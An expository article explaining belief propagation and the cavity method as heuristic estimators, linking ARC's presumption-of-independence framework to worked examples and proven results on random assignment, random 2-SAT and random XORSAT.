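# The cavity method and belief propagation as heuristic estimators: what they predict, what has been proved, and what follows for neural networks

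## Estimating by treating neighbours as independent

Belief propagation and the cavity method are closely related techniques for estimating the properties of large systems of interacting variables. The variables may be the unknowns of a logic puzzle, the bits of a garbled transmission or the atomic magnets in a piece of metal. Each variable interacts directly with some of the others, called its neighbours. Both techniques simplify the problem by removing one variable and treating its former neighbours as statistically independent of each other. Belief propagation is an algorithm for one given system, while the cavity method calculates the properties of a typical member of a random family of systems, such as all logic formulas with a given number of clauses. Neither technique is guaranteed to be accurate in general. Mathematicians have since proved the estimates exactly right for some families,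 but physicists had to correct them for others.

We need estimates because there are so many configurations. Three hundred yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰⁰ joint settings, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Answering many natural questions requires a sum over all of them, such as how many settings satisfy a list of constraints, or in what fraction of the satisfying settings a particular variable equals 1 (its marginal probability). Physicists call the weighted count of all configurations the partition function, Z. For a constraint problem, where a solution has weight one and everything else weight zero, Z is the number of solutions.

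Random sampling avoids enumeration but fails when solutions are rare. For example, if a thousand binary variables form a ring and no two neighbours may both be 0, only about one setting in 10⁹² is allowed, so blind sampling would in practice never find one. Cleverer samplers walk at random from solution to solution, and they work for many but not all problems. *Understanding and Improving Belief Propagation* (Mooij, 2008) points out that computing marginals, whether exactly or to within a stated error, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a long list of problems for which nobody has a fast algorithm. Those results concern the worst case. A random instance, meaning a problem drawn from a stated probability distribution, may be much easier, and the ring can be solved with a quadratic equation.

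### Heuristic estimators

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, has tried to give a general account of this kind of estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, begin with an example from number theory. A random whole number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate, so they multiply the two separate probabilities to get 1/ln² N, which gives about N/ln² N such pairs below N. This step uses the presumption of independence, which is to guess that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] if you know no reason for X and Y to be related.

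This estimate can be revised. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Treating x and x + 1 as independent gives the same initial estimate, but one of them is always even, which rules out every pair except 2 and 3. A heuristic probability of this kind accounts for chance, but not for relations that nobody has noticed yet.

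A heuristic estimator is a program that would make such reasoning mechanical. It takes a formal definition of a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, it always returns a number, even with no arguments, and the number changes as arguments are added.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that such a program should have. Its estimates should be linear, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) under any fixed set of arguments. They should respect proofs, meaning that anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 should be able to turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X nonnegative, whatever other arguments are added. If the arguments give no reason to connect X with Y, the estimate of XY should be the product of the two estimates. The other three properties are more routine: the estimate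 of a constant should be that constant, irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments.

They deliberately did not promise that another valid argument would improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and that A = 1 while B = C = −1. The default estimate of A + B + C is 0, and the true value is −1. A correct proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1, which is further from the true value.

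In 2022 the three authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and none is known yet. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an efficient estimator of how often a logic circuit outputs 1 that is linear and respects proofs. It also proves that no efficient estimator can have those two properties and keep every estimated probability between 0 and 1 unless P = PP, which would make exact counting of solutions easy. The two properties are too weak to ensure sensible estimates, because Neyman's algorithm only finds some set of numbers consistent with the proofs supplied. A follow-up from ARC, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), examines several stronger requirements and concludes that they "all seem inadequate in their current forms".

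A small circuit from the 2022 paper shows how the bare presumption of independence can go wrong. The circuit has three random input bits, and its output is the exclusive-or of two AND gates, so it outputs 1 when exactly one of those gates is 1. Treating the two inputs of every gate as independent gives each AND gate a 3/8 probability of being 1, and the output a probability of (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, nearly a half. The output is actually 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, 100 and 001, a probability of 2/8. The estimate is too high because the two AND gates share an input, so they agree, making the output 0, more often than independent gates would.

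With eight inputs, one would just try them all. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a deductive estimate on larger circuits. First, sampling cannot measure tiny probabilities, because it takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². Second, they think an estimate deduced from a circuit's structure reveals something about why the probability has the value it does, which matters to them because they are mainly interested in reasoning about neural networks. The earlier examples of such reasoning they cite include a 2002 paper by Marc Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina, which uses the cavity method to study random k-satisfiability, the problem of satisfying a random logic formula whose clauses contain k variables each.

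### Belief propagation on a tree

Suppose three variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1 and must satisfy two clauses, (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃). If x₂ = 1, both clauses hold and the other two variables are free, which gives four solutions. If x₂ = 0, both x₁ and x₃ must be 1, which gives one more. There are five solutions in total, and x₂ = 1 in 4/5 of them.

The crudest way to use the presumption is to treat the clauses as independent. Each holds for 3/4 of all settings, so the estimate is 8 × (3/4)² = 4.5. Neyman uses the same default for formulas with three variables per clause, where the estimated fraction of settings that satisfy all k clauses is (7/8)ᵏ. The estimate of 4.5 is a little low because the clauses share x₂, and setting x₂ to 1 satisfies both. The mathematician Terence Tao, whose blog post on probabilistic heuristics Christiano and colleagues quote, has a second rule for such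 cases. When events have an obvious correlation and no other is apparent, his rule is to treat them as independent given whatever causes that correlation. Once x₂ is fixed, the two clauses have no unknown in common. Belief propagation (BP) applies this rule at every variable of a system.

The algorithm runs on a factor graph, which has one node per variable and one per constraint and an edge wherever a constraint involves a variable. For the two clauses, called a and b, the graph is a chain: x₁ – a – x₂ – b – x₃. Every edge carries two messages, one in each direction, and a message is a short table with one number for each value of the variable on that edge. The message from variable i to constraint a estimates how likely each value of i would be if a were absent. The message from a to i estimates how compatible each value of i is with constraint a and with everything beyond it. Mooij gives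 the two rules for updating them, here in slightly different notation:

$$\mu_{i\to a}(x_i)\;\propto\prod_{b\in N(i)\setminus a}\mu_{b\to i}(x_i)$$

$$\mu_{a\to i}(x_i)\;\propto\sum_{x_{N(a)\setminus i}}\psi_a(x_{N(a)})\prod_{j\in N(a)\setminus i}\mu_{j\to a}(x_j)$$

N(i)∖a is the set of constraints on i other than a, and N(a)∖i is the set of variables in a other than i. The factor ψₐ is 1 when constraint a holds and 0 when it fails (in other problems it can be any non-negative weight), and ∝ means that the table's entries are rescaled to add up to 1. Both rules multiply probabilities, and each multiplication assumes independence. This assumption is correct if the parts of the system behind the different messages are connected only through the node where the messages meet.

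In the example, the messages give the exact probabilities for x₂ and x₁. Since x₁ has no constraint besides a, its message to a is 1/2 for each value. If x₂ = 1, clause a holds for both values of x₁, and if x₂ = 0, it holds only for x₁ = 1. The message from a to x₂ is therefore 2/3 for the value 1 and 1/3 for the value 0, and by symmetry b's message is the same. Multiplying the two messages gives 4/9 for the value 1 and 1/9 for the value 0, which rescales to P(x₂ = 1) = 4/5. For x₁, we first need the probability that x₂ = 1 if a were absent, which is 2/3. Clause a is certain to hold when x₁ = 1 and holds with probability 2/3 when x₁ = 0, so P(x₁ = 1) = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5.

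The usual name for these estimated marginals is beliefs. Write bᵢ for the belief about a single variable and bₐ for the joint belief about all the variables in constraint a, which one gets by multiplying ψₐ by the messages coming into a. The Bethe formula turns beliefs into a count:

$$Z_{\text{Bethe}}=\prod_a\psi_a(x_a)\;\frac{\prod_i b_i(x_i)^{\,d_i-1}}{\prod_a b_a(x_a)}$$

Here dᵢ is the number of constraints on variable i, and x is any one solution. Once the messages have stopped changing, every solution gives the same value. If all Z solutions are equally likely, each has probability 1/Z, so the count is the reciprocal of any one solution's probability. That probability is the product of the constraint beliefs, divided by bᵢ a total of dᵢ − 1 times for each variable i, because variable i enters the product dᵢ times. For the solution 1, 1, 1, each clause belief is 2/5, and the shared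 variable x₂ has belief 4/5. The probability is (2/5)(2/5)/(4/5) = 1/5, so the count is 5.

This always works on a tree, because removing a node cuts the tree into disconnected pieces, so every independence that the rules assume holds. The messages settle after finitely many rounds, and the work grows with the number of edges rather than with 2ⁿ. The same rules can still run on a graph with loops, and the messages often settle there too. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, show that the fixed points of BP are exactly the stationary points of the Bethe free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the Bethe estimate, written as a function of the beliefs. BP on a graph with loops therefore searches for a stationary point of a function that would be the right one if the graph were a tree.

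### One short loop and one long one

Adding a third clause, (x₁ or x₃), closes the chain into a triangle. At most one variable can be 0, so there are four solutions, and each variable equals 1 in three of them.

All three variables are now in the same position, so every message is described by the same number p, the estimated probability that a variable equals 1 when one of its two clauses is absent. The remaining clause is certain to hold if the variable is 1 and holds with probability p if the variable is 0. Hence p = 1/(1 + p), whose positive solution is 0.618. Starting from p = 1/2 and applying the rule repeatedly gives 0.667, 0.600, 0.625, 0.615 and so on, approaching this solution. The belief that a variable equals 1 is 1/(1 + p²) = 0.724, while the true probability is 0.75. The Bethe formula gives 4.24 solutions, while the true number is 4.

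The error arises because BP treats x₁ and x₃ as independent once x₂ is removed, although a clause joins them directly. Removing x₂ and its two clauses leaves (x₁ or x₃), which has three solutions, and both variables equal 1 in one of them. If q is the probability that both equal 1 in this reduced formula, then P(x₂ = 1) = 1/(1 + q), because x₂ = 0 is possible only when both equal 1. The true value q = 1/3 gives 0.75, but BP uses p² = 0.382 for q.

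In a ring of ten variables with ten such clauses, the fixed point is the same, p = 0.618, because each variable still has two clauses and the rules don't depend on the length of the ring. This time the assumption is nearly true, because removing one variable leaves its former neighbours at opposite ends of a chain of nine. The true q is 34/89 = 0.38202, and BP gives 0.38197.

| Clauses | Clauses treated as independent | BP and Bethe formula | True count |
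|---|---|---|---|
| Two, in a chain | 4.50 | 5 | 5 |
| Three, in a triangle | 3.38 | 4.24 | 4 |
| Ten, in a ring | 57.67 | 122.99 | 123 |

The number of solutions on a ring of n variables can be computed exactly by multiplying n copies of a two-by-two matrix, one for each clause, and taking the trace. The matrix has eigenvalues 1.618 and −0.618, so the count is 1.618ⁿ + (−0.618)ⁿ. The Bethe formula gives only the first term, so its relative error is 0.382ⁿ, which is about 6% for the triangle and less than one part in ten thousand for the ring of ten. In a long ring, the correlation between variables d steps apart is (−0.382)ᵈ. Because correlation fades with distance, a long loop does little harm to the estimate here.

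Michael Chertkov and Vladimir Chernyak generalised this correction to any factor graph in 2006. Their *Loop series for discrete statistical models on graphs* expresses the exact partition function as a finite sum. The first term is the BP estimate, and each other term belongs to a generalised loop, a part of the graph in which every node has at least two neighbours. A ring has only one generalised loop, the ring itself, and for the triangle the series gives 4.236 × (1 − 0.056) = 4. Each loop's term is a product of one factor per node, as *Truncating the loop series expansion for Belief Propagation* explains, so a long loop contributes little if its factors are small. But a large graph can have exponentially many loops, so even small terms can add up. *Beyond Belief Propagation* (2025) builds on the same series for tensor networks, and groups the loops into clusters so that the error falls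 exponentially as larger clusters are included.

Another repair, which Mooij developed from an earlier proposal, corrects the independence assumption directly. It first estimates the joint distribution of each variable's neighbours with that variable removed, then adjusts these estimates until they agree with each other. If the initial estimates treat the neighbours as independent, the method reduces to BP. With better initial estimates, Mooij often found that the error was about the square of the uncorrected error, but the method took much more computing time.

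The triangle also shows that BP is not a heuristic estimator in ARC's full sense, because it is not linear. A linear estimator would give the same total whether it counted all the solutions at once or split them by the value of x₂ and added the two counts. When x₂ = 1, only the clause (x₁ or x₃) remains, and BP correctly counts 3 solutions. When x₂ = 0, the other two variables must be 1, and BP correctly counts 1. These add up to 4, but BP applied to the whole triangle gives 4.24. BP also doesn't take arguments as input, although the loop series comes close to allowing this, since each loop that somebody points out adds a term and revises the estimate.

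### Random graphs and distant correlations

Large random systems contain many loops, but most of them are long. *Critical properties of disordered XY model on sparse random graphs* (2017) gives the usual reason. In a sparse random graph, where the average number of neighbours stays fixed as the number of nodes n grows, the number of nodes at distance r from a given node increases like Cʳ, where C is a constant. Paths leading outwards from a node have little chance of meeting until they have covered a sizeable part of the graph, so the loops through a typical node have length about log n / log C. For a million nodes with four neighbours each, C is 3 and the length is about 13. Shorter loops do occur, but such a graph contains only four or five triangles on average, whether it has a thousand nodes or a billion. Mathematicians call graphs with so few short loops locally tree-like. In a square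 grid, by contrast, every node lies on loops of length four, and these short loops make the estimate inaccurate.

Bandyopadhyay and Gamarnik (2018), in *Counting without sampling. New algorithms for enumeration problems using statistical physics*, prove how accurate the estimate becomes when loops are long, for a problem that includes the ring. The problem has a variable on every node of a graph and an "or" clause on every edge, so two adjacent variables cannot both be 0. (With 0 and 1 swapped, the solutions are the graph's independent sets, which is how they state the problem.) If each variable has r clauses, then r − 1 remain when one is absent, and the message equation becomes p = 1/(1 + pʳ⁻¹). For n variables, the Bethe formula gives 1.618ⁿ solutions when r = 2 and 1.494ⁿ when r = 4. They show that these growth rates become exact as the shortest loop gets longer, in every graph where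 all nodes have r neighbours, and they extend the result to random regular graphs. The guarantee covers only the growth rate, so the estimated number of solutions could still be too high by a constant factor.

In most random families, the number of clauses varies from variable to variable, so no single p can describe the messages. The cavity method instead uses a probability distribution over values of p. For the "or" clauses, the equation is p = 1/(1 + p₁p₂⋯pₖ), where k is the random number of other clauses on the variable and p₁, …, pₖ are drawn independently from the distribution that p itself must have. Physicists usually solve such an equation numerically by keeping a large population of values and repeatedly replacing one of them using the formula, until the distribution of values stops changing. The result describes a typical large instance without the need to generate one.

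Bandyopadhyay and Gamarnik's proof requires more than long loops. The influence of distant variables must also die out, and on regular graphs it does so only up to r = 5. If p changes slightly at every variable far from some node, each step towards the node multiplies the change by −(r − 1)pʳ. This factor is −0.382 for r = 2, −0.98 for r = 5 and −1.11 for r = 6, so at r = 6 the change grows as it travels inwards. A single path transmits the change no better than at r = 5 (it multiplies it by only −0.22), but five paths now meet at every node. The estimate may still be right at r = 6, but an argument that carries the answer over from trees to graphs with long loops no longer works, because variables at the far end of those loops still affect the node.

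Dembo and Montanari (2009), in *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs*, prove more generally that on graphs without short loops the approximation is essentially correct if correlations decay fast enough, in a suitable sense. They also describe the plainest case in which this condition fails. Suppose each of n people holds opinion +1 or −1 and tends to agree with the majority, with strength β. The average opinion m must then satisfy m = tanh(βm). Up to β = 1 the only solution is m = 0. At β = 1.5 there are two more, m = 0.86 and m = −0.86, and a large population is almost always close to one of these two states. Averaged over both states, each person's opinion is 0, so the presumption of independence gives 0 for the average product of two people's opinions. The true average is about 0.74 for any two people, because opinions are very nearly independent within each state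 and the product therefore averages about 0.86² in both.

Dembo and Montanari use the term "coexistence" for when the probability splits into well-separated lumps, with almost none in between. The simplest form of the cavity method, which physicists call replica symmetric, assumes that this does not happen. If there are two lumps related by an obvious symmetry, it is easy to fix this by doing the calculation inside either one. It is harder when there are exponentially many lumps and nobody knows in advance where they are, as with the clusters of solutions in random linear equations.

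### Origins

Researchers in several fields found these equations separately. Hans Bethe in 1935 and Rudolf Peierls in 1936 introduced the approximation in statistical mechanics to study systems whose interactions are not random. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager proposed what is now called belief propagation to decode error-correcting codes in which each parity check involves only a few bits. Judea Pearl rediscovered it in the 1980s for reasoning under uncertainty in artificial intelligence, where it is usually credited to him. The earliest description of belief propagation in the physics literature that Mooij knows of is a 1981 paper by Nakanishi.

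Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Miguel Virasoro introduced the cavity method in 1986 as an alternative to an earlier, more opaque derivation of the properties of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet in which every pair of spins interacts with a random strength. They compared a system of n spins with the same system after removing one, and expressed the behaviour of the missing spin in terms of the rest. Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, writes that physicists did not know at the time that the simplest version of this calculation was related to an algorithm. They used such recursions on paper to find averages, never as a procedure to run on one particular system. He dates the meeting of the two lines of work to between 2000 and 2005.

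## Random assignment and random 2-SAT, where the assumption gives the right answer

The assignment problem is to match N workers to N jobs, one job each, at the lowest total cost, given the cost of each worker on each job. In the random version, these N² costs are drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With two workers there are only two possible matchings, and the cheaper one costs 1.25 on average. With twenty workers there are more than 10¹⁸. If every worker could take their cheapest job, the total would average 1 for any N, because the smallest of N such costs averages 1/N. But several workers often have the same cheapest job, and the cavity method predicts that these conflicts raise the average total to π²/6, about 1.645, when N is large. Mathematicians have proved this in more than one way.

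### From messages to distributions of messages

Belief propagation can search for the best matching in a given table. Here the messages are costs instead of probabilities, because the aim is to minimise a sum. Suppose the graph joining workers to jobs is a tree, and consider the branch hanging from one worker. Let X be the cost of the branch's best matching minus the cost of its best matching without the worker. If the worker takes job i at cost ξᵢ, job i no longer has to be matched within its own branch. This saves Xᵢ, the same quantity defined for job i. The worker takes the job with the lowest net cost, so X is the smallest of the numbers ξᵢ − Xᵢ. Salez and Shah (2009), in *Belief propagation*, use this as the update rule for every message, whether or not the graph is a tree.

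A table for 1,000 workers has two million messages. The cavity method follows their probability distribution instead of their values. Multiply every cost by N, so that a worker's cheapest job costs about 1. The costs facing one worker, in increasing order, then look like the points ξ₁ < ξ₂ < … of a Poisson process of rate 1, a random sequence whose gaps are independent and exponential with mean 1. If the incoming messages are independent, and all messages have the same distribution, that distribution must satisfy

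$$X\;\overset{d}{=}\;\min_i\,(\xi_i-X_i)$$

where the sign means "has the same distribution as" and X₁, X₂, … are independent copies of X.

Aldous (2000), in *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem*, solves this equation in a few lines. Let G(y) be the probability that X exceeds y. For this to happen, no job may have ξᵢ − Xᵢ ≤ y. The number of jobs that do has a Poisson distribution, and its mean is the integral in

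$$G(y)=\exp\Big(-\int_{-y}^{\infty}G(u)\,du\Big)$$

Differentiating shows that X has density G(y)G(−y), which stays the same when y changes sign. Therefore G(−y) = 1 − G(y), and the density is G(y)(1 − G(y)). The only symmetric distribution with a density of this form is the logistic distribution, G(y) = 1/(1 + eʸ).

The cost follows from a rule for when a worker and a job match: their direct cost x must be less than X₁ + X₂, the sum of what it would cost to place each of them elsewhere. Jobs with a scaled cost near x turn up at rate 1, so the average scaled cost per worker is

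$$\int_0^\infty x\,P(X_1+X_2>x)\,dx=\tfrac14 E\big[(X_1+X_2)^2\big]=\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(X)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The first step uses the symmetry of X, the second uses independence, and the last uses the variance of the logistic distribution, π²/3. Scaled costs are N times the real ones and there are N workers, so π²/6 is also the total real cost.

### The prediction and its proofs

Mézard and Parisi (1985), in *Replicas and optimization*, found this value by the replica method, which the cavity method later replaced. The replica method averages Zⁿ, the nth power of the partition function, over random tables for whole numbers n, then extrapolates to n = 0. They worked mainly on matching within a single pool of points, where any two points may pair up and the limit is π²/12, and noted that the limit is twice as large for matching two separate groups. They assumed replica symmetry but wrote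 that they could not be sure it was correct. They also solved thousands of random samples of up to 44 points by computer, and both the extrapolated total length and the distribution of individual link lengths agreed with the prediction.

Two years later, Mézard and Parisi (1987), in *On the solution of the random link matching problems*, checked numerically that small disturbances do not destabilise the replica-symmetric solution. They also calculated that, for individual costs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the total cost falls short of its limit, π²/6, by about 4.05/N, and reported that this matched simulations. Parisi and Ratiéville (2002), in *On the finite size corrections to some random matching problems*, found mistakes in that calculation. A review by Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, gives the correct figure as 3.40/N.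 The mistakes did not affect the limit, and the comparison with simulations had not revealed them.

*Proofs of the Parisi and Coppersmith-Sorkin Random Assignment Conjectures* (Nair, Prabhakar and Sharma, 2005) lists the best rigorous bounds on the cost in the late 1990s as 1.51 from below and 1.94 from above, while simulations gave 1.642. Aldous had shown in 1992 that the cost tends to a limit, by comparing the table with an infinite tree in which the links from each node to its children have Poisson costs. However, some matchings on this tree cost less than is possible on a large table. Matching the root with its cheapest child, then each remaining node with its own cheapest child, working outwards, gives an average cost of 1, which no large table achieves. This matching depends on which node is the root, so Aldous allowed only rules that would choose the same pairs from any root. In the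 proof published in 2001, he showed that the best such rule uses the logistic messages and costs π²/6. It also follows that half of all workers get their cheapest job, a quarter their second cheapest, and a fraction 2⁻ᵏ their k-th cheapest.

Meanwhile, Parisi (1998), in *A Conjecture on random bipartite matching*, guessed the exact average for every N:

$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots+\frac1{N^2}$$

This gives 1.25 for two workers and 1.635 for a hundred, and the infinite sum is π²/6. Parisi had exact results only for N = 1 and N = 2, and tested N = 3, 4 and 5 on about 10⁸ random tables. In 2003 two teams independently announced proofs. Nair and colleagues remove one worker, find the cheapest matching that leaves each particular job free, and sort these N costs. The gaps between successive costs are independent exponential variables with known means, which is enough to derive the average for N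 from the average for N − 1. Linusson and Wästlund, in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem*, prove a more general formula for tables in which some entries are zero. Their proof uses the fact that an entry's probability of belonging to the best matching equals the drop in average cost when that entry becomes zero. Neither proof uses the cavity assumption, so they confirm its answer independently.

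### Why the assumption holds for assignment

Every worker can do every job, so the full graph is far from a tree. But in the optimal assignment, fewer than one worker in 2,000 gets a job with a scaled cost above 10. If we keep only the pairs with scaled cost below 10, each worker has about ten possible jobs, and the whole graph contains about 2,500 loops of length four, whether N is ten thousand or ten million. When N is ten million, almost no worker is near one of these loops.

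Salez and Shah proved that long loops do not carry influence back to where it started. After a fixed number of rounds, belief propagation gives all but a small fraction of workers the right job, and the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy does not grow with N. Since k rounds bring in information from at most k steps away, a worker's best job depends almost entirely on nearby costs. This is called correlation decay. It also keeps the total work proportional to N², the number of entries in the table, compared with N³ for the standard exact method.

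Aldous also proved that any matching that differs from the best one for a fixed fraction of workers has a total cost higher by at least a fixed amount, however large N is. So no near-optimal matching is far from the best one, whereas the majority-opinion model has two opposed states.

The tree gives averages, but Aldous noted that his method could not reach the variance of the total cost. Mordant (2026), in *A central limit theorem for the random assignment problem*, proved that for uniform costs the total is approximately normal, with standard deviation 1.33/√N. The proof has to account for small movements that all the messages make together. Each movement is of order 1/√N, which is too small to affect the limiting average, but it contributes to the variance.

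### Counting the solutions of random 2-SAT

A random 2-SAT formula has n variables and αn clauses. Each clause joins two randomly chosen variables by "or" and negates each of them with probability one half, as in (x₁ or not x₂). Mathematicians have known since 1992 that the satisfiability threshold is α = 1. A solution is easy to find when one exists, but computing a variable's exact marginal is as hard as the hardest counting problems. The typical number of solutions remained unknown until 2021, when Achlioptas, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved in *The number of satisfying assignments of random 2-SAT formulas* that the cavity method predicts it correctly at every density below the threshold.

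The number of solutions grows like eˢⁿ, and the problem is to find s. Treating the clauses as independent gives 2ⁿ(3/4)^(αn) solutions, so s = 0.521 at α = 0.6. This count is exactly the average over all formulas, but a few formulas with a huge number of solutions inflate it. In a typical formula, s is 0.515. With 10,000 variables, this gap changes the estimate by a factor of more than 10¹⁹.

The cavity calculation starts from μ, the probability that a variable is true when one of its clauses is absent. Among the other clauses, let d₊ contain the variable itself and d₋ its negation. In a large random formula these are independent Poisson numbers with mean α. If the variable is true, the d₊ clauses hold automatically, and each of the d₋ clauses needs its other variable to satisfy it. If the variable is false, the roles are swapped. Hence

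$$\mu\;\overset{d}{=}\;\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{d_-}\mu_i}{\prod_{i=1}^{d_-}\mu_i+\prod_{i=1}^{d_+}\mu'_i}$$

where μᵢ and μ′ᵢ are the probabilities that the other variables satisfy their clauses. These have the same distribution as μ because negated and plain variables are equally common. The earlier equation p = 1/(1 + p₁p₂⋯pₖ) is the case with no negations.

This equation has no simple solution like the logistic distribution, so physicists solve it numerically with the large population of values described earlier, a method called population dynamics. The population can start as a million copies of 1/2, with new values of d₋ and d₊ drawn for each update. Achlioptas and colleagues prove that the distribution converges quickly, and their plots use 24 rounds. The result has a spike at 1/2, partly from variables that appear in no clause, which make up 30% of variables at α = 0.6. It also has smaller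 spikes at 1/3 and 2/3 from variables whose only clause has no connection to the rest of the formula.

The Bethe formula then becomes an average over this distribution:

$$s=E\left[\log\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{d_-}\mu_i+\prod_{i=1}^{d_+}\mu'_i\Big)-\alpha\log(1-\mu_1\mu_2)\right]$$

The first logarithm is the change in log Z from adding a variable and its clauses, which number 2α on average. A formula with one more variable should have only α more clauses, so the second term removes the contribution of the extra α. A random clause fails with probability μ₁μ₂. At α = 0.6, the expression gives 0.517 if every μ is still 1/2, and 0.515 once the distribution of μ has converged.

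### How far influence travels

For α below 1/2 the formula splits into small pieces, and elementary counting gives the same answer. Above 1/2 a large fraction of the variables belong to one connected piece with long loops, so the proof must show that distant variables have little influence. A rough calculation suggests why this is true up to α = 1. The log-odds of a variable, log(μ/(1 − μ)), is a sum of terms ± log μᵢ, one for each clause. A small change in the log-odds of neighbour i changes log μᵢ by 1 − μᵢ times as much. By symmetry this factor averages 1/2. Since a variable has 2α neighbours on average, each step multiplies the total change by at most α on average, so the change dies out if α is below 1.

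Achlioptas and colleagues prove a stronger property, which physicists call Gibbs uniqueness. It means that fixing all the variables at a large distance from a given variable, in any way consistent with a solution, hardly changes the probability that the given variable is true. On a tree, they construct the choice of fixed values that pushes the variable most strongly towards true and the one that pushes it most strongly towards false, then show that the difference between the two resulting probabilities shrinks to zero as the distance grows. Both choices depend on the tree, so constructing them seems to use up the randomness needed for the rest of the argument. Achlioptas and colleagues solve this problem with a single distributional equation that describes both the construction and its effect.

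The part of the formula within a fixed distance of a variable is almost always a tree, where BP is exact, and more distant parts have little effect on the variable's marginal. BP therefore gives nearly the right marginal for all but a vanishing fraction of variables. Two randomly chosen variables are usually far apart, so they are nearly independent. This justifies the way the Bethe formula calculates the effect of adding a variable.

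The Bethe formula can be correct under a weaker condition than Gibbs uniqueness. Coja-Oghlan and Perkins (2018), in *Belief propagation on replica symmetric random factor graph models*, prove that for a broad class of random factor graphs, if two randomly chosen variables are nearly independent, then the true messages (the marginals after deleting the relevant constraints) approximately satisfy the BP equations on almost every edge. If the Bethe estimate of log Z per variable also converges, its limit is correct. The majority-opinion model with β = 1.5 does not satisfy the near-independence condition, because any two people's opinions are correlated.

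To check the condition in practice, Coja-Oghlan and Perkins suggest a property called non-reconstruction. It also limits the influence of distant variables, but only when their values come from a typical configuration rather than the worst possible one. Non-reconstruction implies that two randomly chosen variables are nearly independent, but the converse is false. In random graph colouring, near-independence persists at densities where typical distant colours still influence a node. The estimate can therefore be right even where Gibbs uniqueness fails.

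The theorem assumes that every configuration has positive weight, so broken clauses can be penalized but not forbidden. Exact 2-SAT forbids them, so it needed its own proof. The theorem also shows only that the right messages nearly solve the BP equations, but the algorithm might still fail to find them from a given starting point.

For clauses with k ≥ 3 variables, Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues (2025), in *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited*, prove that the Bethe formula gives the correct growth rate at every density up to the point where Gibbs uniqueness fails. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, but they give a new lower bound on it. Uniqueness holds if d(k − 1)(1 − e^(−d/2)/2)^(k−2) < 2, where d = kα is the average number of clauses per variable. For k = 2 this reduces to α < 1, the exact answer. An upper bound comes from earlier work by Andrea Montanari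 and Devavrat Shah. In terms of clause density, the results are:

| Variables per clause | Large connected piece appears | Uniqueness holds at least up to | Uniqueness fails at the latest by | Satisfiability threshold (a prediction for k ≥ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 1.54 | 9.93 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 21.12 |

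These were the first exact growth rates for k ≥ 3 at densities where the formula has a large connected piece. They cover about a tenth of the range in which physicists predict that solutions exist for k = 3, and about one percent for k = 5. Extending the results up to the uniqueness threshold would still leave most of that range uncovered, so a proof at higher densities has to rely on a weaker form of independence.

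## Random linear equations, where solutions split into clusters

The 3-XORSAT problem is to solve linear equations such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, where each unknown is a bit (0 or 1) and only the parity of a sum matters, so 1 + 1 = 0. A random system has n bits and m = αn equations, each with three randomly chosen bits and a random right-hand side. Any given setting of the bits satisfies each equation with probability 1/2, so the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. The satisfiability threshold, the density α at which solutions run out, is about 0.918, lower than the value of 1 that this average suggests.

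Belief propagation leads to the same wrong answer. If two bits of an equation are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is their sum, and the equation gives no information about its third bit. Messages of 1/2 are therefore a fixed point at every density, and the Bethe formula uses them to estimate that there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ solutions. This estimate is correct up to α = 0.918. At α = 0.95 and n = 1,000, it gives 2⁵⁰ solutions, but almost every such system has none.

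A small system shows how the average can mislead. The four sums x₁ + x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₄ + x₅, x₂ + x₄ + x₆ and x₃ + x₅ + x₆ contain every bit twice, so they always add up to 0. If the four right-hand sides add up to 1, which happens half the time, there is no solution. Otherwise the fourth equation follows from the other three, and there are eight solutions. The average is 4, which is 2⁶⁻⁴, but no system of this form has four solutions. Large random systems almost never contain a small set of equations like this. Above density 0.918, however, they contain sets of this kind that include a fixed fraction of all the equations.

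### Stripping a system to its core

If a bit occurs in only one equation, we can ignore that equation until the end and then choose the bit to satisfy it. So we delete both. This may leave other bits with only one equation, so we delete each of those bits along with its equation, and continue until nothing is left or every remaining bit occurs in at least two equations. What remains is called the core. Given a solution of the core, we can restore the deleted equations in reverse order, choosing the bit deleted with each one to satisfy it. The whole system is therefore solvable exactly when its core is.

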